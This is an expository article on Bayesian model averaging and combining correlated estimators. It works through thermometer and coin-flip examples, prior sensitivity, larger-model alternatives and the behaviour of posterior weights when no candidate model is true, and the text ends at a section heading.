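# Bayesian model averaging and the combination of correlated estimators

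## Rival models and repeated measurements

An ensemble is a set of models, estimators or judges, called members, whose outputs are combined into one answer. Most combination rules give each member a weight that determines how much its output counts, with the weights summing to one. Bayesian model averaging (BMA), the standard rule in Bayesian statistics, averages the members' predictions, weighting each member by the probability, given the data, that it is the model that produced them. Other rules base the weights on the size of each member's past errors or the share of its past votes that were correct. The simplest rule gives every member the same weight.

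The best available rule for combining models or estimates under one set of assumptions can be a poor one under another. Which assumptions fit depends on whether the members are competing accounts of the data, of which at most one is right, or several measurements of the same quantity. It also depends on which quantities in the problem are independent of each other. Explaining these distinctions takes a few statistical terms, which a weather station can illustrate.

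### Estimators and their errors

*Measurements*, a page by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, describes climate reference stations that carry three platinum thermometers, each in its own fan-ventilated shield. Every hour, the agency's data centre combines the three readings into one official temperature, using either the median or an average depending on which pairs of instruments agree to within 0.3°C. The three thermometers form an ensemble for estimating the unknown air temperature.

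An *estimator* is a function of the data used to guess an unknown quantity. For example, the median of the three readings is an estimator. Cowan and Lista (2025), in *Statistics*, a reference chapter for particle physicists, note that there is no fundamental rule for constructing estimators, so people choose among them by their properties.

The *bias* of an estimator is its average value over many repetitions minus the true value. Palecki (2012) shows a station record in which a failing sensor reads 1.5°C higher than the other two. If those two are right, the failing sensor's bias is +1.5°C.

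The *variance* is the average squared distance of the estimator from its own mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A thermometer that reads 0.2°C too high half the time and 0.2°C too low the other half has no bias, a variance of 0.04 (°C)² and a standard deviation of 0.2°C.

The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the truth, and it combines the two:

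$$\text{MSE} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

If the failing sensor's readings also scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2, its mean squared error is 0.04 (variance) + 2.25 (squared bias) = 2.29. Averaging a thousand of its readings, each with independent scatter, would divide the variance by a thousand but leave the squared bias unchanged.

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities go up and down together. It is the average product of their deviations from their own means. Suppose that over four hours thermometer A errs by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, while thermometer B errs by +0.2, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The four products are 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, so the covariance is 0.04. *Correlation* is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to +1. Here it is 0.04 / (0.224 × 0.2), or about 0.89.

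The correlation that matters for an ensemble is the one between its members' errors. Two working thermometers on the same mast give almost perfectly correlated readings because both follow the day's warming and cooling, and this is not a fault. Each thermometer's error is its reading minus the true temperature. The error correlation, ρ (rho), is the correlation between two members' errors across cases.

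### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A hypothesis is a statement about how probable the data are, and its *prior* is the probability that someone gives it before seeing the data. A technician who knows that one sensor in twenty is faulty starts with a prior of 0.05 for a fault.

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. If a faulty sensor disagrees with its neighbours in 80% of hours and a sound one in 1%, then after one disagreement the likelihoods are 0.80 for "faulty" and 0.01 for "sound". They need not add up to one, because each is calculated under a different hypothesis.

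The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after the data. Bayes' theorem gives it as prior times likelihood, divided by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses considered:

$$P(H \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(\text{data} \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

For the technician that is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0095), or 0.81, so a single hour has raised the probability of a fault from 5% to 81%. The denominator sums only over the hypotheses on the list. If a bird has nested in the shield and nobody listed that possibility, it gets no probability, and the probabilities of "faulty" and "sound" still add up to one.

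### Two kinds of ensemble

Economists mainly use geography, trade and institutions to explain why some countries grow faster than others. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, recounts that influential early studies each looked at only a few models. Some concluded that institutions were the only robust driver of development, and another found that trade dominated. Later analyses that averaged over many more models found that all three played a part.

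Theories of growth do not exclude one another, since a country may owe its growth to both its harbours and its courts. The models in this literature do, because each is usually a regression with an exact list of explanatory variables and assumes that every other variable has no effect. One much-used data set covers 72 countries and 41 candidate variables, which makes 2⁴¹ possible lists, about 2.2 trillion. These are rival models because they all describe the same data and at most one of them can be true.

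The choice among rival models can change even the sign of an estimate. Steel cites a study of capital punishment in the United States that used 20 models, which differed in how they treated states with no murders, among other things. Their estimates of the net lives saved by each execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9.

The thermometers are a different sort of ensemble. All three can be within a tenth of a degree of the true temperature at the same time, so it makes no sense to ask which one is the true thermometer. The review *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) opens with another example, an ox-weighing competition in 1906 where Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the animal's weight. The median guess was within nine pounds of the actual weight. The guesses and the thermometer readings are both repeated measurements, meaning several noisy readings of one quantity.

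A weight means something different for rival models than for repeated measurements. If two members give estimates of 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each gets half the weight, the average is 2.5 in both cases.

Suppose two estimates, 2 and 3, each have a variance of 0.25 and a weight of one half. If they are rival models' forecasts of next year's economic growth in percent, each weight is the probability that the model is true. The average is 2.5%, which neither model has as its central forecast. The combined variance is 0.5, of which 0.25 is the variance within each model and 0.25 comes from uncertainty about which model is true, so the standard deviation is about 0.71. If the estimates are instead readings of the same temperature from two thermometers with independent errors, each weight is a share in an average, and 2.5 is a better estimate than either reading. The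 variance of the average is half of 0.25, so the standard deviation is about 0.35, half that of the first case.

The weights also behave differently as evidence accumulates. With rival models, one model's weight should rise towards 1 while the others fall towards 0. For this reason, Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, describes BMA as "soft model selection", in which the weights are spread out only because there are too few data so far to tell the hypotheses apart. With thermometers, a longer record determines the shares more exactly, but the second-best instrument is still worth keeping because its readings help to cancel the errors of the best.

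Many ensembles can be treated as either rival models or repeated measurements. Five econometric models of inflation are rival accounts of the economy, but their forecasts are also five estimates of the same number. Wang and colleagues note that the literature sometimes uses "model averaging" and "forecast combination" interchangeably, although the two have different aims. They also report Hendry and Clements's view, which treats the unknown future value as a parameter and each forecast as an estimate, and so a measurement, of it.

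Bayes' theorem can be used to combine estimates as well as to average over rival models. *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) traces one such scheme to work by Winkler and Morris in the 1960s and 1970s. A decision maker starts with a prior for the quantity of interest, treats the experts' probability forecasts as data, and updates the prior on them. The unknown in this scheme is the quantity itself, whereas in BMA it is which model produced the observations.

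### Where independence comes in

Two quantities are independent when knowing one does not help predict the other. Independent errors have zero correlation, but zero correlation does not guarantee independence. Independence can be assumed in three places, and a method may need it in one but not the others. These places are easier to see in a table with a row for each observation and a column for each member.

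One place is between the rows. When observations are independent, a model's likelihood for the whole data set is the product of its likelihoods for the single observations, which Cowan and Lista write as

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i;\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and f for the probability density it gives to one observation. For a thermometer this means that an error at nine o'clock is no guide to the error at ten. For the growth theories it means that each of the 72 countries is a separate piece of evidence.

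Giving every model the same prior also introduces a kind of independence assumption. Equal priors treat each model on the list as a separate idea, although rival models cannot be strictly independent, because the truth of one makes the others false. In the growth regressions, the assumption involves literal independence: giving all 2⁴¹ lists of variables the same prior is equivalent to deciding whether to include each variable by an independent toss of a fair coin, even if two of the variables measure nearly the same thing. The equivalent at the weather station would be to trust every line of an inventory equally when one thermometer appears on two of them.

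The last independence assumption is between the columns, and it applies when a rule pools the members' outputs. The outputs are assumed to be conditionally independent given the truth, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one member's output gives no information about another's. NOAA calls its three thermometers independent, and they are separate instruments in separate shields, but if a technician had calibrated all three against one faulty standard, they would share its error. Experts' errors can also be related because experts read the same things and share information, so Clemen and Winkler (1986) used a model of forecasters' errors that allows for positive dependence.

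Forecasters, statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed their combination rules separately. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) merged two sets of airline passenger forecasts with weights based on past errors. Statisticians and econometricians derived model averaging from Bayes' theorem, in a form that Leamer had described by 1978. Machine-learning researchers built ensembles from large numbers of often weak models, solely for prediction. This tradition is different enough that Steel leaves it out of a survey of model averaging.

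## Bayesian model averaging: weights from posterior probabilities

Edward Leamer's *Specification Searches* (1978) treats the correct model as another unknown and assigns a probability to each candidate. BMA then follows from the rules of probability. Few people used it before the 1990s, when faster computers and new theory made the calculations practical (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, 2006).

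### The formula

The law of total probability applies to any list of statements of which exactly one is true. To find the probability of an event, take each statement, multiply its probability by the probability of the event if that statement is true, and add up the products. Let D be the observed data, y the next observation and M₁ to M_K the models. If the statements are "model M_k produced the data", the law gives

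$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid M_k, D)\,P(M_k \mid D)$$

This is the BMA forecast. Each model's forecast counts in proportion to P(M_k | D), its posterior model probability, which comes from Bayes' theorem:

$$P(M_k \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_{j} p(D \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}$$

Most models have parameters, such as a coin's probability of heads or the slope of a regression line, and the probability of the data depends on their values. The term p(D | M_k) is therefore an average over the possible values θ_k, weighted by the prior on them. It is the marginal likelihood:

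$$p(D \mid M_k) = \int p(D \mid \theta_k, M_k)\,p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\,d\theta_k$$

Each model's forecast p(y | M_k, D) is also an average over θ_k, but it is weighted by the posterior on the parameters, because by then the data have narrowed down the plausible values.

BMA thus needs two kinds of prior, one over the models and one over the parameters inside each model. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, describe the combination as one large model that generates data in three stages. It draws a model from the prior over models, then parameter values from that model's prior, and then the data. P(M_k | D) is the probability, given the data D, that the first stage drew M_k.

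The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is their *Bayes factor*. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds.

### A coin with two models

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and gets seven heads. Under model F, the coin is fair. Under model U, the probability of heads is an unknown number θ with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Each model has a prior probability of one half.

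There are 120 ways to arrange seven heads among ten flips, so under F the probability of seven heads is 120/1024, or 0.117. Under U it is

$$\int_0^1 120\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.091$$

The Bayes factor is 0.117 / 0.091, or 1.29 in favour of F, although 70% heads looks more like a biased coin. A bias of exactly 0.7 would give the data a probability of 0.267, more than twice what F gives. But U's prior also covers values near 0 and 1, where seven heads in ten flips is very unlikely, and averaging over all values gives each of the eleven possible counts the same probability, 1/11. The physicist David MacKay used the term *Occam factor* for this penalty on flexible models.

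| | Model F (fair) | Model U (unknown bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of 7 heads in 10 | 0.117 | 0.091 |
| Posterior probability | 0.563 | 0.437 |
| Probability that the next flip is heads | 0.500 | 0.667 |

The last entry for U is the mean of its posterior on θ, which is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2). The BMA forecast for the next flip is

$$0.563 \times 0.5 + 0.437 \times 0.667 = 0.573$$

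BMA also gives a variance. Write w_k for the posterior probability of model k, m_k and V_k for the mean and variance of the unknown quantity under that model, and m for the averaged mean. Then

$$\text{Var} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k V_k}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (m_k - m)^2}_{\text{between models}}$$

Let θ be the coin's long-run share of heads. F fixes θ at 0.5, so its variance under F is zero. Under U, θ has mean 0.667 and variance 0.0171. The within-model part of the total variance is 0.437 × 0.0171 = 0.0075. The means differ by 1/6, so the between-model part is 0.563 × 0.437 × (1/6)² = 0.0068. The total variance is 0.0143, which gives a standard deviation of 0.12. An analyst who kept only F, because it was more probable, would report no uncertainty about θ.

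With more flips, the weights move towards one model, but faster towards U than towards F. Seventy heads in 100 flips cut the probability of F to 0.2%. Fifty heads in 100, the result that most favours F, raise it only to 89%, because many of the biases that U allows, such as 0.48 or 0.53, would produce fifty heads almost as often as a fair coin does.

The growth regressions described earlier have 2.2 trillion models, too many to add up one by one. The usual method is to sample models instead, which is practical for ordinary linear regression with convenient priors because the marginal likelihood has an exact formula. An algorithm starts with one list of variables and picks a neighbouring list at random, for instance by adding or dropping a variable. It always moves to the new list if that list has the higher posterior probability, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new list's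 posterior probability divided by the old one's. In the long run it visits each model in proportion to its posterior probability.

### Why no other forecast does better on average

Suppose a mint makes half its coins exactly fair and gives each of the others a bias picked at random between 0 and 1. This matches the priors of the coin example exactly, so no rule for forecasting a coin's eleventh flip from its first ten can beat BMA on average.

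One way to score a forecast is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Let r(y | D) be any rival forecast based on the same data. Among all the customers who see data D, the next observation follows the distribution p(y | D), because that is what the law of total probability calculates. The rival's expected loss therefore exceeds that of BMA by

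$$\sum_y p(y \mid D)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid D)}{r(y \mid D)}$$

This sum is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x, setting x = r/p shows that the sum is at least Σp − Σr. That difference is zero or more because the probabilities p add up to one and the probabilities r add up to at most one. The sum is zero only if the rival forecast equals the BMA forecast. This result holds for every possible D, so it also holds on average over D.

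For squared error the forecast is a single number a, and its expected loss given the data is

$$E[(y-a)^2 \mid D] = \text{Var}(y \mid D) + \big(E[y \mid D] - a\big)^2$$

Only the last term depends on a, and it vanishes when a is the mean of the BMA forecast.

Among customers who see seven heads in ten, BMA has an expected log loss of 0.683, compared with 0.693 for always using F and 0.702 for always using U. The gains are small because a single flip is hard to predict with any method.

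The guarantee holds on average over all the coins the mint makes. For a customer with a fair coin, F alone would have given a better forecast. Steel accordingly describes BMA as minimising a prior-weighted mean squared error, and notes that it can do worse than plain least squares in some problems with few candidate variables.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on y following the distribution p(y | D). For that, exactly one of the listed models must have produced the data, which is the true-model assumption. If none of them did, the weights can settle on a poor model. The likelihoods must also be correct, and for the coin that includes the flips being independent. Entering the same flips twice makes the weights too extreme.

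The priors must be right as well. Suppose that 99% of the mint's coins are fair. The same ten flips then give F a posterior probability of 0.992, and the correct forecast for the next flip is 0.501. An analyst who keeps the equal priors still forecasts 0.573, which is worse than the forecast of 0.5 from assuming that every coin is fair.

The proof does not assume that the members' errors are independent. For all customers who saw seven heads in ten flips, F forecasts 0.5 and U forecasts 0.667, so if y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the errors are y − 0.5 and y − 0.667. These errors differ by a constant, so their correlation is exactly 1, yet BMA is still the best possible forecast for these customers. The sum over models contains each model's forecast and posterior probability, but no term for the correlation between models' errors. No such term is needed because the law of total probability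 treats the models as alternatives, rather than treating their forecasts as separate pieces of evidence about y.

### Weights that depend on the parameter priors

In practice, people rarely have records, such as a mint's, from which to set the prior probabilities of the models. Equal priors over a short list of models are easy to defend, and a large data set can usually correct them. The priors on the parameters within each model cause more trouble.

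Suppose a technician compares a thermometer with a trusted reference for 100 hours. The differences average 0.06°C and scatter independently with a standard deviation of 0.2°C, so the standard error of the average is s = 0.02°C and the average is z = 3 standard errors from zero. Model N holds that the thermometer has no bias. Model B holds that it has a constant bias, with a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation A. If the two models have equal priors, the posterior odds are

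$$\frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \sqrt{1+\frac{A^2}{s^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{A^2}{A^2+s^2}\right) \approx \frac{A}{s}\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

where the approximation holds when A is much larger than s.

| Prior standard deviation A of the bias (°C) | Probability of no bias | Estimated bias under model B (°C) | BMA estimate of the bias (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
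| 1 | 0.36 | 0.060 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.060 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.060 | 0.001 |

A technician who uses only model B gets practically the same answer with any of these priors. With BMA, the correction to the thermometer shrinks from 0.053°C to almost nothing as the prior widens. Choosing a very wide prior to appear neutral therefore strongly favours the model with no bias. Clyde and George describe the same problem in regression, where it is called the Lindley–Bartlett paradox. Andrew Gelman, a statistician and prominent critic of model averaging, points out in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (2011) that whether A is 100 or a million has no effect on inference within a model, but changes the model's posterior probability in proportion to 1/A.

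Collecting more data does not remove this dependence. For a model with d parameters and n observations, a standard approximation to the marginal likelihood is

$$\ln p(D \mid M) \approx \ln p(D \mid \hat\theta, M) - \frac{d}{2}\ln n + \ln p(\hat\theta \mid M) + c$$

where θ̂ is the best-fitting value of the parameters and c depends on neither n nor the prior. The first term measures fit and grows with the data. The third is the height of the prior at θ̂, and it neither grows nor shrinks. Within a single model it multiplies the probability of every nearby parameter value by about the same amount, so it cancels. Between models it does not cancel, and a prior ten times as wide makes a one-parameter model ten times less probable relative to the others, whether n is a hundred or a million. Steel, who cites Kass and Raftery (1995) on this, contrasts it with estimates inside a model, which are usually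 much more robust.

The dependence matters less when the evidence is overwhelming. After 10,000 hours with an average difference of 0.06°C, z would be 30, and no sensible value of A would make model N plausible. But if the average over the same period were 0.006°C, z would be 3 again, and every tenfold increase in A would multiply the odds by ten, as before. The prior therefore matters most when the models fit about equally well, which is also when averaging differs most from picking the best model.

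A flat prior over an infinite range does not integrate to one, so it is defined only up to a multiplicative constant. Steel points out that this constant carries over into the marginal likelihood and leaves the posterior model probabilities undetermined. Such priors are safe only for parameters that all the models share, such as the intercept in a set of regressions, because the constant then cancels.

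Many analysts avoid choosing a prior by using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln p(D \mid \hat\theta, M) + d\ln n$$

Weights proportional to P(M) e^(−BIC/2) approximate the posterior model probabilities. The formula keeps the first two terms of the approximation above and drops the other two, including the height of the prior. Dropping them amounts to implicitly choosing the *unit-information prior*, a normal prior that carries as much information as one observation. For the thermometer this means A = 0.2, because single readings scatter by 0.2°C. With BIC, the probability of no bias is then about 10%, as in the first row of the table. A technician who has seen sensors fail by 1.5°C might prefer A = 1, which gives 36%.

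Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in their tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, acknowledge that critics consider this prior too wide and so too favourable to simple models. They reply that this makes BIC conservative, so the evidence for an effect is solid if BIC still supports it. They therefore suggest reporting BIC results as a baseline alongside results from other priors. This defence is reasonable when the real effects are small compared with the scatter of single observations. It does not apply to the thermometer, where the plausible faults are larger than the scatter and BIC is the less cautious choice.

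Regression studies often use the *g-prior*, in which a single number g sets the spread of the prior on the coefficients. Adding a variable that does not improve the fit then divides a model's marginal likelihood by √(1+g). Steel lists several popular choices of g, including the number of observations and the square of the number of candidate variables. For the growth data, with 72 countries and 41 variables, these give 72 and 1,681, so adding a useless variable divides the marginal likelihood by about 8.5 under the first choice and 41 under the second. Both choices are respectable, but they can lead to different conclusions about which variables drive growth. A common remedy is to put a prior on g itself, so that the data help determine its value. No prior has become standard, and Porwal and Raftery (2022) compared eight priors over models in combination with three over parameters.

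### An example: predicting body fat

Hoeting and colleagues tested BMA by predicting percentage body fat from 13 simple measurements, such as weight, abdomen size and wrist size, in data from 251 men. Including or excluding each measurement gives 2¹³ = 8,192 regression models. The researchers gave every model the same prior probability, gave the coefficients a wide but proper prior, and calculated each model's posterior probability.

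The most probable model had only 14% of the posterior probability, and the top ten together had 57%. Three standard selection procedures, run on the full data, all chose the same model, which had eight predictors. Age was significant at the 5% level in that model, but the models that include age had only about 5% of the posterior probability in total.

For the predictive test, they fitted the models to the first 142 men and predicted the body fat of the other 109. Each method produced an interval for each man that should contain his true value with 90% probability. According to Wang Shujia's Chinese lecture notes, *第十一章 贝叶斯模型平均*, the BMA intervals contained the true value for 90.8% of the men, while the intervals from each model picked by a selection procedure did so for less than 85%. A single model's intervals were too narrow because they left out the uncertainty about which model was right.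 With other splits of the data, the procedures selected different models, but the results were much the same.

The test included only 109 men, so the standard error of a coverage figure near 90% is almost three percentage points. The gap between BMA and the selected models is seven men or a few more.

The same data show how sensitive the weights are to the choice of priors. R-bloggers' tutorial *Replicating the Body Fat Example from "Bayesian Model Averaging"* repeats the analysis with a g-prior chosen to resemble the original prior closely. The ranking of the models is similar, but the top model's weight rises from 14% to 20%. The probability that wrist size belongs in the model was 62% in the original analysis, but it is 53% in Wang's notes, which use a software package's default priors for both the models and the coefficients.

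### One larger model instead of an average

Some Bayesians think that averaging over a list of models is the wrong approach. Radford Neal wrote in a doctoral thesis that a statistician gains nothing by deliberately keeping a model simple when the problem is clearly complicated. If a simple model beats a complex one, Neal argued, the statistician should build a different complex model that captures whatever made the simple one succeed. Gelman quotes the passage with approval in *Bayes, Jeffreys, prior distributions, and the philosophy of statistics* (2009) and prefers continuous model expansion, in which the statistician writes one model that contains the rivals as special cases and uses the data to estimate where between them the answer lies.

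In the coin example, an analyst can replace F and U with the Beta(a, a) family of priors on θ, which are centred on one half and cluster more tightly there as a increases. After seven heads in ten flips, the forecast is (7 + a)/(10 + 2a). Setting a = 1 gives U, and letting a grow without limit gives F. At a = 8.7 the forecast is 0.573, which matches the BMA forecast without requiring the analyst to ask which of two models is true.

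The two approaches give different forecasts when there are more data. Suppose that 1,000 flips give 510 heads. BMA puts 95% of the weight on F and forecasts 0.5005 for the next flip, while the smooth prior with a = 8.7 gives 0.510. BMA is closer if the coin is exactly fair, and the smooth prior is closer if the coin is slightly biased. The choice therefore depends on whether a parameter could plausibly have exactly the special value. A coin could plausibly be exactly fair, but it is harder to believe that wrist size has exactly zero association with body fat once the other twelve measurements are known. In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, Gelman accepts that giving a zero coefficient positive probability is one way to shrink estimates towards zero, but does not find it a sensible model for Gelman's own applications.

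Defenders of BMA reply that it already is one larger model. Clyde and George's three-stage description presents it that way, and a commenter on Gelman's blog, in an exchange with Gelman (2016), described averaging as a hierarchical model with a discrete top-level parameter. Gelman accepts this if the large model makes sense as a whole. Problems arise when people set up the submodels separately, each with a wide prior that is harmless by itself, and then average them with weights that depend on how wide those priors happen to be. In *Incoherence of Bayesian data analysis* (2012), Gelman also concedes that continuous expansion is a limiting case of discrete averaging and has a similar weakness. It needs a joint prior over all the parameters of the larger model, and default choices, such as making the parameters independent, often cause problems that were not obvious in the smaller model.

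*David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011) quotes a reply in which MacKay told Gelman that the two of them really agreed about Occam factors. That is plausible, because an Occam factor comes from the integral in the marginal likelihood, whichever models are considered, while Neal's advice is about which models to consider.

David Draper, commenting on the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, fitted the body-fat data by least squares with all 13 predictors and no shrinkage. The model's 90% intervals covered 86.4% of the men held back for testing, which is better than the selected models and worse than BMA. Draper then simulated a data set ten times as large with the same means and correlations. With that much more data for each parameter, the full model covered 89.2% of new cases, close to the nominal 90% without any averaging.

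This fits Gelman's concession that averaging or selection can beat the full model if an analyst must use uninformative priors on every coefficient. Gelman prefers the larger model once it has an informative prior that shrinks the coefficients. Least squares corresponds to the uninformative case, so Draper's comparison does not show how a full model with a good shrinkage prior would have done against BMA on the 251 men. For non-nested models, Gelman still recommends a single model that expands continuously on all of them, but admits to not usually building one.

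## When none of the models is true

The proof that no forecast beats BMA on average requires that one of the listed models produced the data. Few real lists meet that condition. No growth regression includes everything that makes a country richer, and no decision tree describes exactly how patients fall ill. The BMA formula still gives such a list weights that add up to one, but they are no longer the probabilities that each model is true.

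### Closed, complete and open lists

*Bayesian Theory* (1994), a textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, distinguishes three ways in which a list of models can relate to the truth. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define them as follows:

- *M-closed*: one of the listed models produced the data, though nobody knows which. This is the true-model assumption.
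- *M-complete*: a true model exists outside the list. The analyst could describe it, but works with the listed models because they are easier to calculate with or to explain.
- *M-open*: the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

The mint example is M-closed because models F and U cover every coin the mint makes. An engineer has an M-complete problem if she has a full simulation of how sunlight and a weak fan heat a thermometer but compares only "no bias" with "constant bias". The growth regressions are M-open.

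Statisticians disagree about how to distinguish M-complete from M-open problems. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve M-open for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes this disagreement and assumes the M-complete case, because a theorem about large samples must refer to a true process.

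For BMA, it matters whether the list of models is M-closed, meaning that it contains the true model. Gutierrez-Pena (2022), paraphrasing Bernardo and Smith, holds that assigning probabilities to the models makes no sense in the M-complete case, because the analyst already believes in a different model. BMA software assigns them anyway. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), the packages typically start from a non-informative prior over the list, assuming that it contains the true model.

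### Why the weight goes to a single model

The optimality proof contained a sum that gives the extra log loss from forecasting with the wrong distribution. Statisticians call it the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* and use it to measure how far a model f is from the true distribution g:

$$\text{KL}(g,f) = \sum_y g(y)\,\ln\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}$$

Write KL₁ and KL₂ for the divergences of two models that have no free parameters and equal priors. With n independent observations, their posterior odds satisfy

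$$\ln\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{f_1(y_i)}{f_2(y_i)} \approx n\,(\text{KL}_2-\text{KL}_1)$$

because the average of the terms in the sum approaches KL₂ − KL₁ as n grows. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the model with the smaller divergence. If the models have parameters, the same holds with each divergence taken at the best-fitting parameter values. The penalty for extra parameters grows only with ln n, so it cannot keep up with a term that grows with n.

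Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate models are M₁, with a probability of heads of 0.42, and M₂, with 0.6. Their divergences are 0.0130 and 0.0204, a difference of 0.0074 per flip. The typical odds for M₁ are about 1,700 to 1 after 1,000 flips and about 10³² to 1 after 10,000. BMA eventually forecasts heads with a probability of 0.42. A mixture with a weight of 5/9 on M₁ and 4/9 on M₂ would forecast exactly 0.5, the true probability.

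BMA never arrives at that mixture because the two procedures describe different ways of producing data:

$$\text{BMA: } \sum_k w_k \prod_{i} f_k(y_i) \qquad\qquad \text{mixture: } \prod_{i} \sum_k w_k\, f_k(y_i)$$

BMA assumes that one model, drawn at random at the start, produces every flip, whereas in the mixture a model is drawn at random for each flip. The BMA prior gives the mixture zero probability, which no amount of data can raise.

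The same point follows from a result that *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) credits to Bissiri and colleagues (2016), who showed that a posterior has a use even if every model is wrong. Applied to a list, the posterior model probabilities are the weights q that minimise

$$\sum_k q_k\,\big[-\ln p(D \mid M_k)\big] + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{P(M_k)}$$

Posterior weights minimize the sum of two terms. The first is a weighted average of the models' losses on the data, which is smallest when all the weight is on the model with the smallest loss. The second holds the weights near the prior, but it does not grow with the data. Posterior weights are therefore still a defensible way to identify the single model with the lowest log loss. The loss of a mixture is minus the logarithm of the averaged forecasts, not a weighted average of the separate losses, so it can be lowest when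 several models share the weight.

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that posterior weight concentrates on the closest model. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the conditions for a finite list of models: independent observations, finite divergences, a single closest model, and a prior above zero for each model. None of these requires the closest model to be close to the truth. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) warns that a model may get a high probability only because the alternatives are worse. The weight moves to the closest model even when a much simpler one is nearly as good. In one of that paper's examples, the models described the data as a blend of bell curves, and the posterior kept shifting towards more curves as the sample grew from 40 to 4,000.

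### Equally wrong models

If two models are equally far from the truth, the drift in the odds disappears, and it seems natural that each should keep half the weight. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, showed that the opposite happens. In their simplest example the coin is again fair, and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. With equal priors, the posterior odds are

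$$\frac{P(0.4 \mid D)}{P(0.6 \mid D)} = \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{\text{heads}\,-\,\text{tails}}$$

An excess of 12 heads is enough to give the 0.6 model more than 99% of the weight, however many flips there were. The typical excess of heads or tails is about √n, which is 32 for a thousand flips and 1,000 for a million. Large samples therefore almost always produce an extreme weight:

| Flips | Share of data sets in which both models keep more than 1% of the weight |
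|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

Half of the extreme results favour one model and half favour the other. For example, if 10,000 flips give 5,050 heads, the odds are 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of 0.6. But the observed share of heads, 0.505, is 19 standard errors from 0.6 and 21 from 0.4, so both models fit the data very badly. The weights don't reflect this because they depend only on how well the models fit relative to each other.

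A model that is slightly less wrong eventually gets nearly all the weight, but before that the worse model can often get it over a wide range of sample sizes. Yang and Zhu compared 0.42 with 0.6, the pair used above. After 1,000 flips the log odds have an expected value of 7.4 in favour of 0.42, but their standard deviation is 11.5. The worse model, 0.6, has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets of that size. This happens in more than 1% of data sets for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 flips.

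The problem can persist when the models have free parameters. Yang and Zhu also drew data from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and fitted two models that estimated the mean, one assuming too large a variance and the other too small a one. When the two were equally wrong, the weights again went to 0 or 1 as the sample grew. If the models become identical at their best-fitting parameter values, the weights do not concentrate at 0 and 1, but they vary from one data set to the next and do not converge to one half.

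This research was meant to explain why BMA-style probabilities of family trees in evolutionary biology are often implausibly high. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Different assumptions about how DNA changes can produce conflicting trees, each with a probability close to 1. Every analysis simplifies the chemistry of DNA, so every candidate tree comes with a wrong model. In one simulation, the right tree with its wrong model was slightly closer to the truth than its rivals, yet with 10,000 positions the method still accepted a wrong tree at the 1% level in 16.6% of data sets.

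Yang and Zhu consider the defence that this is "user error", since the user left the true model off the list. The defence works for the coin, because adding a model with a probability of exactly 0.5 would quickly take the weight from both of the others. For the trees, the equivalent is to add a tree in which several species split off at the same instant. That tree may make no biological sense, and the results then depend heavily on its prior. Yang and Zhu also point out that checks on whether a single model fits the data have long existed. Such a check would reject both coin models at 10,000 flips.

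Some people average models in this way without choosing to. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024) showed in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* that this can happen in programming languages where users write statistical models as code with random branches. If the number of unknowns depends on the branch, the ordinary Bayesian posterior is a BMA over the branches. As in other uses of BMA, the branch that gets nearly all the weight can change with a new sample of data.

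### Seventeen to one

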